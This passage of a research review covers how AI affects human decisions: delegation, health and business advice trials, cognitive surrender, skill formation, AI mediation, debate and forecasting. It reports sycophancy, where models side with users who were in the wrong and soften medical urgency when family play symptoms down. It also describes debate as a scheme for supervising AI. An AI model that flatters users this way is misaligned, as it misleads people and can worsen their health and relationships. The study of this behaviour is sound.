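| AI's answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| AI's answer and an AI-written explanation | 72.5% |

The AI alone scored 60%, so students who read its explanations outscored it. They may have found it easier to check a verbal argument against a verbal question than against a picture. But these students corrected only 47.5% of the AI's errors. The results suggest that no single display will work everywhere, but the study can't establish which difference between the two tasks mattered, because each group had just 20 students and the tasks used different models and explanations.

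### Training AI to supply what people miss

Developers could also reduce the overlap. Alex Moehring, a co-author of the radiology study, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that AI could focus on information people are not already using. The goal would be "the best possible AI tool for humans", which may not be the most accurate AI.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a small language model to read a text and an existing recommendation, then list relevant facts that the recommendation missed. In training, the model receives a reward only if those facts are in the text and would improve the best possible decision.

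In one experiment, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw the opinion of one group of human raters, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of a larger, more varied group. People were right 49.8% of the time with no further help and 60.9% of the time when they were also given the missing facts. When they instead saw the direct predictions of a model trained only for accuracy, they were right 48.2% of the time, even though those predictions contained more useful information in theory.

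This is the most direct evidence that an AI can help people more by supplying what they lack than by giving them its best answer. However, 60.9% is a modest score on a yes-or-no question, and a majority opinion can be wrong. The training also requires many past cases with known answers, which aren't available for rare or moral decisions. What counts as missing also depends on the user. A cardiologist who reviewed a medical version noticed that it had left out a patient's history of heart problems.

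### Asking a second person to break ties

Instead of changing what people see, an organisation can change how it combines their judgments with the AI's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a simple rule:

1. A person and an AI decide independently.
2. If they agree, the organisation accepts their answer.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

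Suppose two people answer a yes-or-no question, and an AI decides when they disagree. Each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The final decision is then right 82.6% of the time, which is better than the AI alone or a majority vote of three such people (78.4%). If the AI's accuracy rises to 90%, the accuracy of the final decision rises only to 86.8%, which is worse than the AI alone. The two people disagree 42% of the time, so only 42% of the AI's improvement carries over to the final decision. With two equally accurate people, that share can never exceed half.

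Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrests and forecasting. The rule was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the AI alone was more accurate than the rule in all six. The rule also can't catch a mistake that the first person and the AI share. Because the study reanalyzed old answers, it doesn't show how carefully people would work if they knew an AI was also deciding.

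The rule is therefore most useful where the law or public trust requires a person to approve every decision.

### Handing the decision to the AI

An organisation can also let the AI decide some cases by itself. In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and leave the rest to people, who would also see the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues found that showing people the prediction added a negligible benefit beyond this automation. Cohen and colleagues calculated afterwards, using the answers from the best group of students, that a similar rule would have scored 69.5% on the visual puzzles, compared with that group's 60.5%.

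The main danger is an AI that is confident and wrong. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a safeguard in which experts grade a sample of the AI's answers. The organisation then uses the grades to decide which answers to release and which to send to an expert, so that the error rate among released answers stays below a chosen limit.

When people delegate only some of their decisions to an AI, it becomes harder to tell whether their own judgment has improved. Suppose a person gets 90% of 60 easy cases right and 50% of 40 hard ones, or 74 out of 100. If an AI takes over the easy cases and gets 95% of them right, the total rises to 77. The person's recorded accuracy falls from 74% to 50% because they now handle only the hard cases, even though their judgment has not changed.

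When people delegate a decision fully to an AI, any improvement comes from the AI's judgment alone. If the mayor hands the river estimate to the new AI, the error variance falls from 1 to 0.25. The town gains a lot, and researchers running a trial might record the gain as uplift, but the mayor is no better at judging rivers. Without practice, the mayor may even get worse, which the next section covers.

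The mayor would still have to judge when to delegate, which depends on how reliable the AI is. Byun and Wilder assume the person doesn't know this. The mayor can eventually learn how reliable the AI is on river levels by comparing its estimates with the actual levels. But there is no similar record for checking its answers to moral questions, such as whether to risk rescuers' lives.

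## How good is AI advice, and what does relying on it do to people?

Many people now ask chatbots for advice and then decide for themselves. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

AI advice often looks good to experts and to the people who receive it, but it doesn't reliably lead to better decisions. In a British trial, people with chatbots made no better medical decisions than people without them. In Kenya, AI business advice had no detectable effect on average and seemed to harm weaker businesses. Other experiments show that people often accept wrong answers from AI and can learn less when it does their work. There is much less evidence on whether people lose skills they already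 had.

### Four ways to grade advice

Suppose someone with a sudden, severe headache asks a chatbot what to do. Researchers could grade the advice in four ways.

| Measure | Question | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rubric | Does the reply contain what doctors think it should? | Whether the person understands and follows it |
| User rating | Does the person like the reply? | Whether the reply is right |
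| Decision | Does the person go to hospital? | Whether the choice turns out well |
| Outcome | Does the person recover? | How much was due to the advice and how much to luck |

Outcomes, such as changes in people's health or income, matter most, but measuring them usually takes a randomised trial and months of waiting. A computer can apply a rubric in seconds, so most published scores for AI advice come from rubrics.

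### Grading health advice by rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is one of the main benchmarks of health advice. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 health conversations. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria that physicians wrote for a good reply. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model judges whether the reply meets it. The score for a conversation is:

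score = points for all the criteria met / total of the positive points available

An invented rubric for the headache might look like this:

- Tells the person to get emergency care now: +10
- Names other warning signs to watch for: +5
- Uses plain language: +3
- Suggests resting at home first: −8

A reply that recommends emergency care in plain language would score 13/18, or 72%. One that lists warning signs in plain language but never mentions emergency care would still score 8/18, or 44%, despite omitting what the person most needed to know. The benchmark then averages scores over all conversations, which can hide such failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that the best models' average scores doubled within a year, but worst-case performance was a third lower than the average, and models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

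OpenAI's o3 scored 60% on HealthBench when the benchmark came out, compared with 32% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. On LLMReference's *HealthBench* page, the top score in June 2026 was 57.0%, from a preview of GPT-5.6. The newer score is adjusted for length, so the lower number doesn't mean that models got worse. Longer replies tend to meet more criteria, so without the adjustment a model can gain points by saying more.

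A newer version, *HealthBench Professional*, uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as questions about a patient's care. At least three physicians revise each rubric until they settle on it. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* listed these scores in May 2026:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| MDIA v1.0.53 | 62.7 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
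| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |

Answers written by physicians ranked below all of these. However, when OpenAI launched the original HealthBench, it acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, so the format may favour AI. OpenAI also created both benchmarks and sells some of the systems that do well on them, which raises the same concern as Anthropic's role in the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

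AI advice did much worse in a test of one decision, how urgently someone should seek care. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product. According to *CARE-Bench*, its advice was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. An accurate, clear and polite reply can therefore still direct someone to the wrong level of care.

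### The Oxford trial

Neither kind of test includes a person who has to describe the problem and act on the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did. Bean and most of the other researchers are at the University of Oxford.

1. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each. The five options ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance.
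2. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that would be relevant to each scenario.
3. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 members of the British public to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.
4. Participants imagined they had the symptoms, then chose what to do and named the conditions they had in mind.

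The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as people with one, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the others would have.

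Bean and colleagues found that information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 people left out important details in their first message, and only 7 of those added more later. Second, many people didn't use a correct suggestion when they got one. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions people finally listed were only slightly more accurate.

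Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that two people described the same brain haemorrhage to a chatbot in similar terms. The chatbot told one to rest in a dark room and perhaps take a painkiller. It told the other, who wrote that the headache had come on "suddenly" and was the worst ever, to go to the emergency room.

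The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% overstates the loss in the decision itself. Participants chose the right action 43% of the time overall, so they would have gained only about 13 percentage points by always following the recommendations the models gave when shown the full scenario. The models' own score is also a generous standard, because no patient describes symptoms as completely as a doctor's written summary does.

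The trial also shows why developers can't rely on tests without human users. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. When AI models played the patients, they got better results than the human participants, and the two sets of results were only weakly related.

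The three chatbots are now old, and the participants had no real symptoms. A current model might ask better questions, which would fix part of the first loss. The ChatGPT Health results are the closest evidence on a newer product, and they suggest that the advice still had serious problems in early 2026. But they come from written cases, so only a repeat of the trial with current models and real people could show whether people have become better at using the advice.

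### AI advice for businesses in Kenya

Profits are a better test of business advice than a rubric. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. The researchers randomly gave some of them access to a business assistant powered by GPT-4 and tracked revenues and profits over five months.

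The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average, but the effect depended on how well a business had been doing before the experiment. The assistant made weaker businesses do nearly 10% worse and may have made stronger ones do over 15% better.

These two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference seems to have come from which suggestions they followed. A chatbot might suggest both lower prices and a new product, and the owner has to know which one suits the business. The same advice, with the same rubric score, can therefore help one owner and hurt another. This suggests that good advice can replace judgment but can also require judgment to use well, so the people who most need help may benefit less from it than others do.

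The evidence for a difference between the groups is stronger than the evidence for each group's own result. An earlier version of the paper reported that strong performers "benefited" by just over 15% and weak ones did about 8% worse, while the final version reports only that strong performers "may have benefited". A newer model might give owners more help choosing among its suggestions, as a good human adviser would.

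### Advice that tells people what they want to hear

User ratings can be misleading because people like to hear that they are right. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too much. It includes contradicting users to comfort them, as when someone admits "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

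The researchers then ran three experiments to see how this affects people. In two, participants imagined being in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up to do one or the other. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

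| Experiment | Participants | Effect of agreement on feeling right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants who got the agreeable replies also rated them 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted the AI more. In the first and third experiments, their stated likelihood of returning with similar questions was 13% higher. Developers often train models on users' approval and want users to return, so they have an incentive to provide agreeable advice even though it made participants less willing to admit fault.

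Warning labels may not help much. Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much. Some participants described the agreeable models as "objective" or "fair".

The experiments don't show that agreement always makes people's judgment worse. Every participant received either approval or criticism, so the researchers can't say how much of the difference came from each. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some people may have been right to refuse to apologise. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of error, because the forum had already judged the person to be in the wrong. The experiments also mostly measured intentions, and Cheng and colleagues didn't follow participants to see whether anyone apologised.

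Other people's opinions can also sway a model's advice. In borderline cases in the ChatGPT Health tests, the odds that the advice changed were much higher when friends or family played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, 95% interval 3.7 to 36.6; *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). The change was usually toward less urgent care. People whose family tells them "it's probably nothing" may have the greatest need for an independent opinion.

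Models can also give way to philosophical arguments. Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, asked models whether they agreed with a position, then challenged their answers with arguments such as the claim that a model has no stable self and so can't have stable values. Seven open-weight models gave up at least part of their position on 23% to 87% of the questions, but rarely abandoned it completely. The measure is rough, because two human graders agreed only 70% of the time on whether a model had given way. A lower percentage also isn't always better, because changing position is sometimes the right response to an argument.

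### Accepting wrong answers

People sometimes accept an AI's answer without checking it, even when they could have worked out the right answer themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from using a tool such as a calculator for part of a problem while still thinking about the rest.

They tested it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to others.

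| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 45.8% |
| People with AI, when it was right | 71.0% |
| People with AI, when it was wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without AI (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept wrong answers, and people who scored higher on an intelligence test were less likely to.

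These figures are worrying, but they don't mean that people would be better off without AI. If the chatbot is right on a share p of the puzzles, the average accuracy of people with access to it would be:

71.0% × p + 31.5% × (1 − p)

This is higher than the 45.8% for people alone whenever p is above about 36%, assuming people rely on the chatbot just as much whatever its accuracy. Current models would solve nearly all such puzzles, so accepting their answers would usually be sensible. Shaw similarly says in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that AI can improve judgment in many settings and that the main issue is knowing when it does. The main danger is in subjects where AI is often wrong and people don't realise it.

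In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave found that people can get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected the AI's wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
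| Correct when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct on a puzzle without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People rejected twice as many wrong answers and also accepted slightly more right ones, so they weren't just becoming more suspicious of every answer. But when the chatbot was wrong, they still did worse than on the puzzle they solved without one. The experiment combined the reward with the feedback, so it can't show which helped. If the feedback was essential, the remedy will be hard to apply to the decisions that most need judgment, because someone who asks an AI whether to change careers won't find out within seconds whether the answer was right.

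### Failing to learn and losing a skill

Shaw and Nave measured mistakes that people made while the AI was available, but someone who accepts its wrong answer may still be able to solve the puzzle alone later. To find out whether using AI affects people's own abilities, researchers have to test them afterwards without it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment with 52 software developers, most of them junior. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two features with a programming library they had never used, and the researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had not. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference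 that could easily be due to chance.

Researchers at Anthropic, which ran the study, watched recordings of participants' screens and sorted the participants into six groups based on how they used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
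| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who asked for explanations learned about as much as those without AI, and people who asked only about concepts were also among the fastest. This suggests that people can get help from AI and still learn. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked more questions may have been keener to learn.

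A lower quiz score here means that people learned less about something new, not that they lost an ability they already had. The quiz came right after the task, and Anthropic says it's unclear whether the scores predict long-term skill. A developer who delegated the first task might catch up after a month of using the library, or fall further behind if they kept delegating.

Medicine provides some evidence of lost skill. Shaw and Nave cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who found that after doctors had used AI regularly, they were worse at endoscopy without it. The study was observational, so something else that changed over the same period might explain the decline.

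School and university results are even harder to interpret. In a pilot analysis, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that students scored much higher on assignments for which they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. But the exams also differed from the assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the gap doesn't show whether AI made students less able to work alone. A convincing study would randomly assign people to work with or without AI for months, then test both groups without it, both on skills they already had and on new ones.

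AI can also have lasting benefits. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The persuasive power that makes an AI's flattery harmful can help people when the AI disagrees with them for good reasons.

Developers have started to offer modes meant to help people learn, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode and a Learning mode in Anthropic's coding tool, but Shen and Tamkin didn't test these modes. People may also not choose to use them. In Ming's forecasting pilot, participants hated the tool that asked them questions instead of giving them answers.

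## Does AI help groups deliberate?

Groups such as juries, hospital teams and town councils make many important decisions. When they deliberate, members exchange reasons before deciding and may change their minds. AI can take part by drafting a statement for the group, prompting quiet members to speak, or arguing one side of a question.

AI mediators have helped small groups find statements that most members endorse. In a recent experiment, an AI facilitator also helped groups reach the right answer more often. But there is little evidence from real public decisions. A group whose members all consult the same AI may also lose some of the variety of opinion that makes its combined judgment accurate.

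### Four outcomes of deliberation

Suppose five residents of the mayor's town discuss whether a proposed flood wall would hold in a severe storm. Researchers could measure four outcomes:

- **Agreement:** do more residents end up on the same side?
- **Accuracy:** is that side right?
- **Understanding:** can residents explain why others disagree with them?
- **Fairness:** does the group's final statement give the minority's view enough weight?

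A group can reach more agreement while becoming less accurate. Suppose five residents are discussing whether a flood wall would hold. If the three who wrongly think it would persuade the two who know it wouldn't, agreement rises from 60% to 100% and accuracy falls from 40% to zero. A better discussion might leave the group split but make both sides less certain. Whether safety is worth losing the view of the river can't be checked against a correct answer, so agreement on that question can't show that the group judged well.

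### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each question took about 15 minutes:

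1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on that person's opinion.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots and runs a simulated election, in which everyone's ballot counts equally.
5. The participants rank the leading statements themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
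6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the group ranks those.
7. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election favours statements that many people can accept. Suppose the system predicts these rankings for the five residents:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
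|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Build the wall | Study it first | Don't build it |
| One | Study it first | Build the wall | Don't build it |
| Two | Don't build it | Study it first | Build the wall |

"Study it first" is only one resident's first choice, but it beats each of the other statements by three votes to two. The machine can use a voting rule called the Schulze method, which always picks a statement that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. Whether the wall would hold affects the result only through what the residents already believe.

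### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with people by asking one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. This modest lead over amateurs doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional mediator.

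Deliberation with the machine also increased agreement. The gap between the shares of a group for and against a position grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Agreement did not change among 372 other people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. But they never discussed those opinions, so the result doesn't show that AI mediation works better than an ordinary conversation. Opinions also seemed to converge when a group preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having any mediator, human or AI.

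The results on fairness are encouraging. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and a text analysis found that the first statements gave its views the same weight. After the critiques, that weight rose to 36%. Even so, the majority gained supporters in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in only 20% to 26%, so a minority can shrink even when the statement represents it fairly.

In spring 2023, the researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts, but this one did not, and the machine doesn't check facts. Participants may have changed their minds because they heard better reasons,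 or because people who knew no more than they did were persuasive. None of these results shows which explanation is right, or measures how well people understood the other side.

### Is agreement the right goal?

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design overvalues agreement and leaves people little to do except supply opinions and rate statements. Participants write alone and never speak to one another. They don't choose the questions either. A language model drafted them, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a related objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be designed to end in consensus.

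The machine's designers reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement instead of hiding it, and that people may endorse the statement because they think the process was fair. They also argue that writing in private protects people from social pressure. But they accept that it gives people less chance to build trust and empathy. *Computation and Deliberation*, in *Communications of the ACM*, also treats these as essential to democratic participation. How much this loss matters depends on the purpose. A council that needs wording for a policy may lose little by keeping residents apart, while a town recovering from a bitter dispute may need its residents to meet.

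### From five people to a thousand

AI mediation is attractive mainly because it might work for groups far too large for a human mediator. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest how 1,000 residents could deliberate. An AI would write a statement of common ground for each of 100 virtual tables of ten people, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters. Each of the 111 statements would combine only ten inputs, so residents could check whether it reflected those inputs.

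Nobody has shown that AI can write useful group statements for large groups. The experiments used groups of up to five, and a statement that 1,000 people can accept might have almost no content. In a group that large, it would also be hard to notice if the AI had invented some of the opinions in its summary. And if the model is worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write in standard English, the simulated election will represent them less accurately.

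A faster mediator also doesn't give participants more time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that they still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. Its solution is to have AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That could include many more opinions, but the people represented might never hear an argument that would have changed their minds.

Public bodies and other organisations have run more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar processes, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* AI is starting to help analyse large consultations. *Eighteen months in, Democratic Commons charts a path for bias-aware AI* describes a platform from the civic technology organisation Make.org that identifies points of consensus and controversy in online debates and lets people correct the AI's summaries. Such a tool could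 save organisers a lot of reading. To find out whether it improves decisions, researchers would have to compare consultations that use it with ones that people analyse themselves.

### Can an AI facilitator make groups more accurate?

Groups often make mistakes because their members talk about what everyone already knows and never mention facts that only one of them has. Psychologists study this with hidden profile tasks, in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling its members' private information.

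In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave such a task to 138 groups of three strangers, who had to choose the best of three job candidates over text chat. For each candidate, each person knew four facts that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator followed the chat. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or argue for another candidate if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The facilitator did not know the facts about the candidates or which one was best.

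| Facilitator | Groups that all chose the best candidate | Private facts shared about that candidate (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 1.7 |
| AI that messaged members privately | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 1.9 |
| AI that messaged the whole group | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 2.3 |

This is a large gain, and the AI produced it by improving the discussion rather than supplying an answer. However, the measure mixes accuracy with agreement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. If two members would have been right anyway and the AI helped them persuade the third, the group would move from "wrong" to "correct" even though its majority stayed the same.

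An earlier, larger experiment was less encouraging. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose a city for a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator got groups to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the final choice. The newer experiment used a stronger model, GPT-5, and had it challenge early agreement. Either difference might explain the better result. Unlike a debate about asylum policy, both tasks had a correct answer, which the researchers had built in.

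### Debate between AI systems

AI can also help people judge by arguing both sides. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AIs defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Each debater is meant to expose the other's mistakes.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test with 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general subject. In a comparison condition, a single AI argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

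| Judge | What the judge saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One AI advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate helped people correct mistakes, but their accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only slightly above it. In another condition, participants answered a question on a related topic after the debate and got 58.4% right. This was not significantly better than guessing, so it's unclear whether they had learned anything they could use elsewhere.

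The remaining conditions added a discussion after the debate, either with other people or with two AI models. Neither kind of discussion significantly improved accuracy. Among people who talked to each other, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Combining people's separate answers worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants afterwards and gave more weight to confident answers, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

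Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Gemma got much worse, and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse by an amount that could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 was still right far more often than people were, probably because it had learned many of the facts in training, so debate had less to add.

Some of the AI experiments show that pressure to agree can reduce accuracy. Researchers formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some copies to hold a false belief about the subject. When the panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels where most copies started with the true belief, it fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Copies in the minority tended to give in to the majority, somewhat more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

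Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did better. Their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. But the judges also had different invented personalities, so the improvement may not have come from using different models.

### When AI forecasters deliberate

Groups of different models also seem to gain more from discussing forecasts than groups of copies of the same model. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament to groups of three models. Each model made a forecast, read the forecasts and reasoning of all three, and forecast again. The groups contained either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of one of them.

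The researchers scored each group's median forecast by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.693.

| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
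| Copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The groups of different models improved by about 4%, while the groups of copies of the same model did not improve. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because only one of the four changes was statistically significant, and it would not have been after a correction for running four tests.

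The reason for the improvement is also unclear. The models can't have gained much by pooling facts, because the extra information did not make their first forecasts significantly better. Using different models might help because they make different mistakes, but Xu and colleagues note that the study didn't measure this directly.

Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. In other research, the correlation for human forecasters is usually about 0.1 to 0.3.

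The correlation determines how much a group gains by averaging. If each of n forecasters has an error variance of 1, and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the error variance of their average is:

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

Compared with a single forecast, averaging three would cut the error variance by 53% for people, if the correlation between their errors is 0.2, but by only 15% for AI models, if theirs is 0.77.

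### How shared advice can weaken a crowd

The same formula shows how AI advice can make each person more accurate but the crowd less accurate. Suppose 100 people estimate how high the river will rise, each with an error variance of 1. Everyone then averages their own estimate with the same AI estimate, which has an error variance of 0.5 and an error unrelated to theirs.

| | One person | Average of 100 people with independent errors | Average of 100 people with a correlation of 0.2 |
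|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | 0.010 | 0.208 |
| With AI | 0.375 | 0.128 | 0.177 |

With AI, each person becomes much more accurate, but if people's own errors are independent, the crowd's error variance becomes about 13 times as large. This is because averaging almost cancels people's own errors but can't remove the AI error that all their estimates share.

Shared AI advice does the most harm to crowds whose members think independently. If people already share many errors, as in the last column, the advice improves the crowd's estimate too. In this example, it starts to help the crowd once the correlation between people's errors exceeds about 0.16, which is within the usual human range.

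*Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) found in experiments that AI advice made people more accurate individually, but their answers became more alike and they contributed less knowledge that the AI lacked. In simulations based on the experimental data, crowds with AI advice did far worse than those without it. This harm to crowds was only simulated, and the experiments predate today's chatbots. In the 2023 forecasting experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, AI help improved individual forecasts much more clearly than the group's median, which is consistent with these findings.

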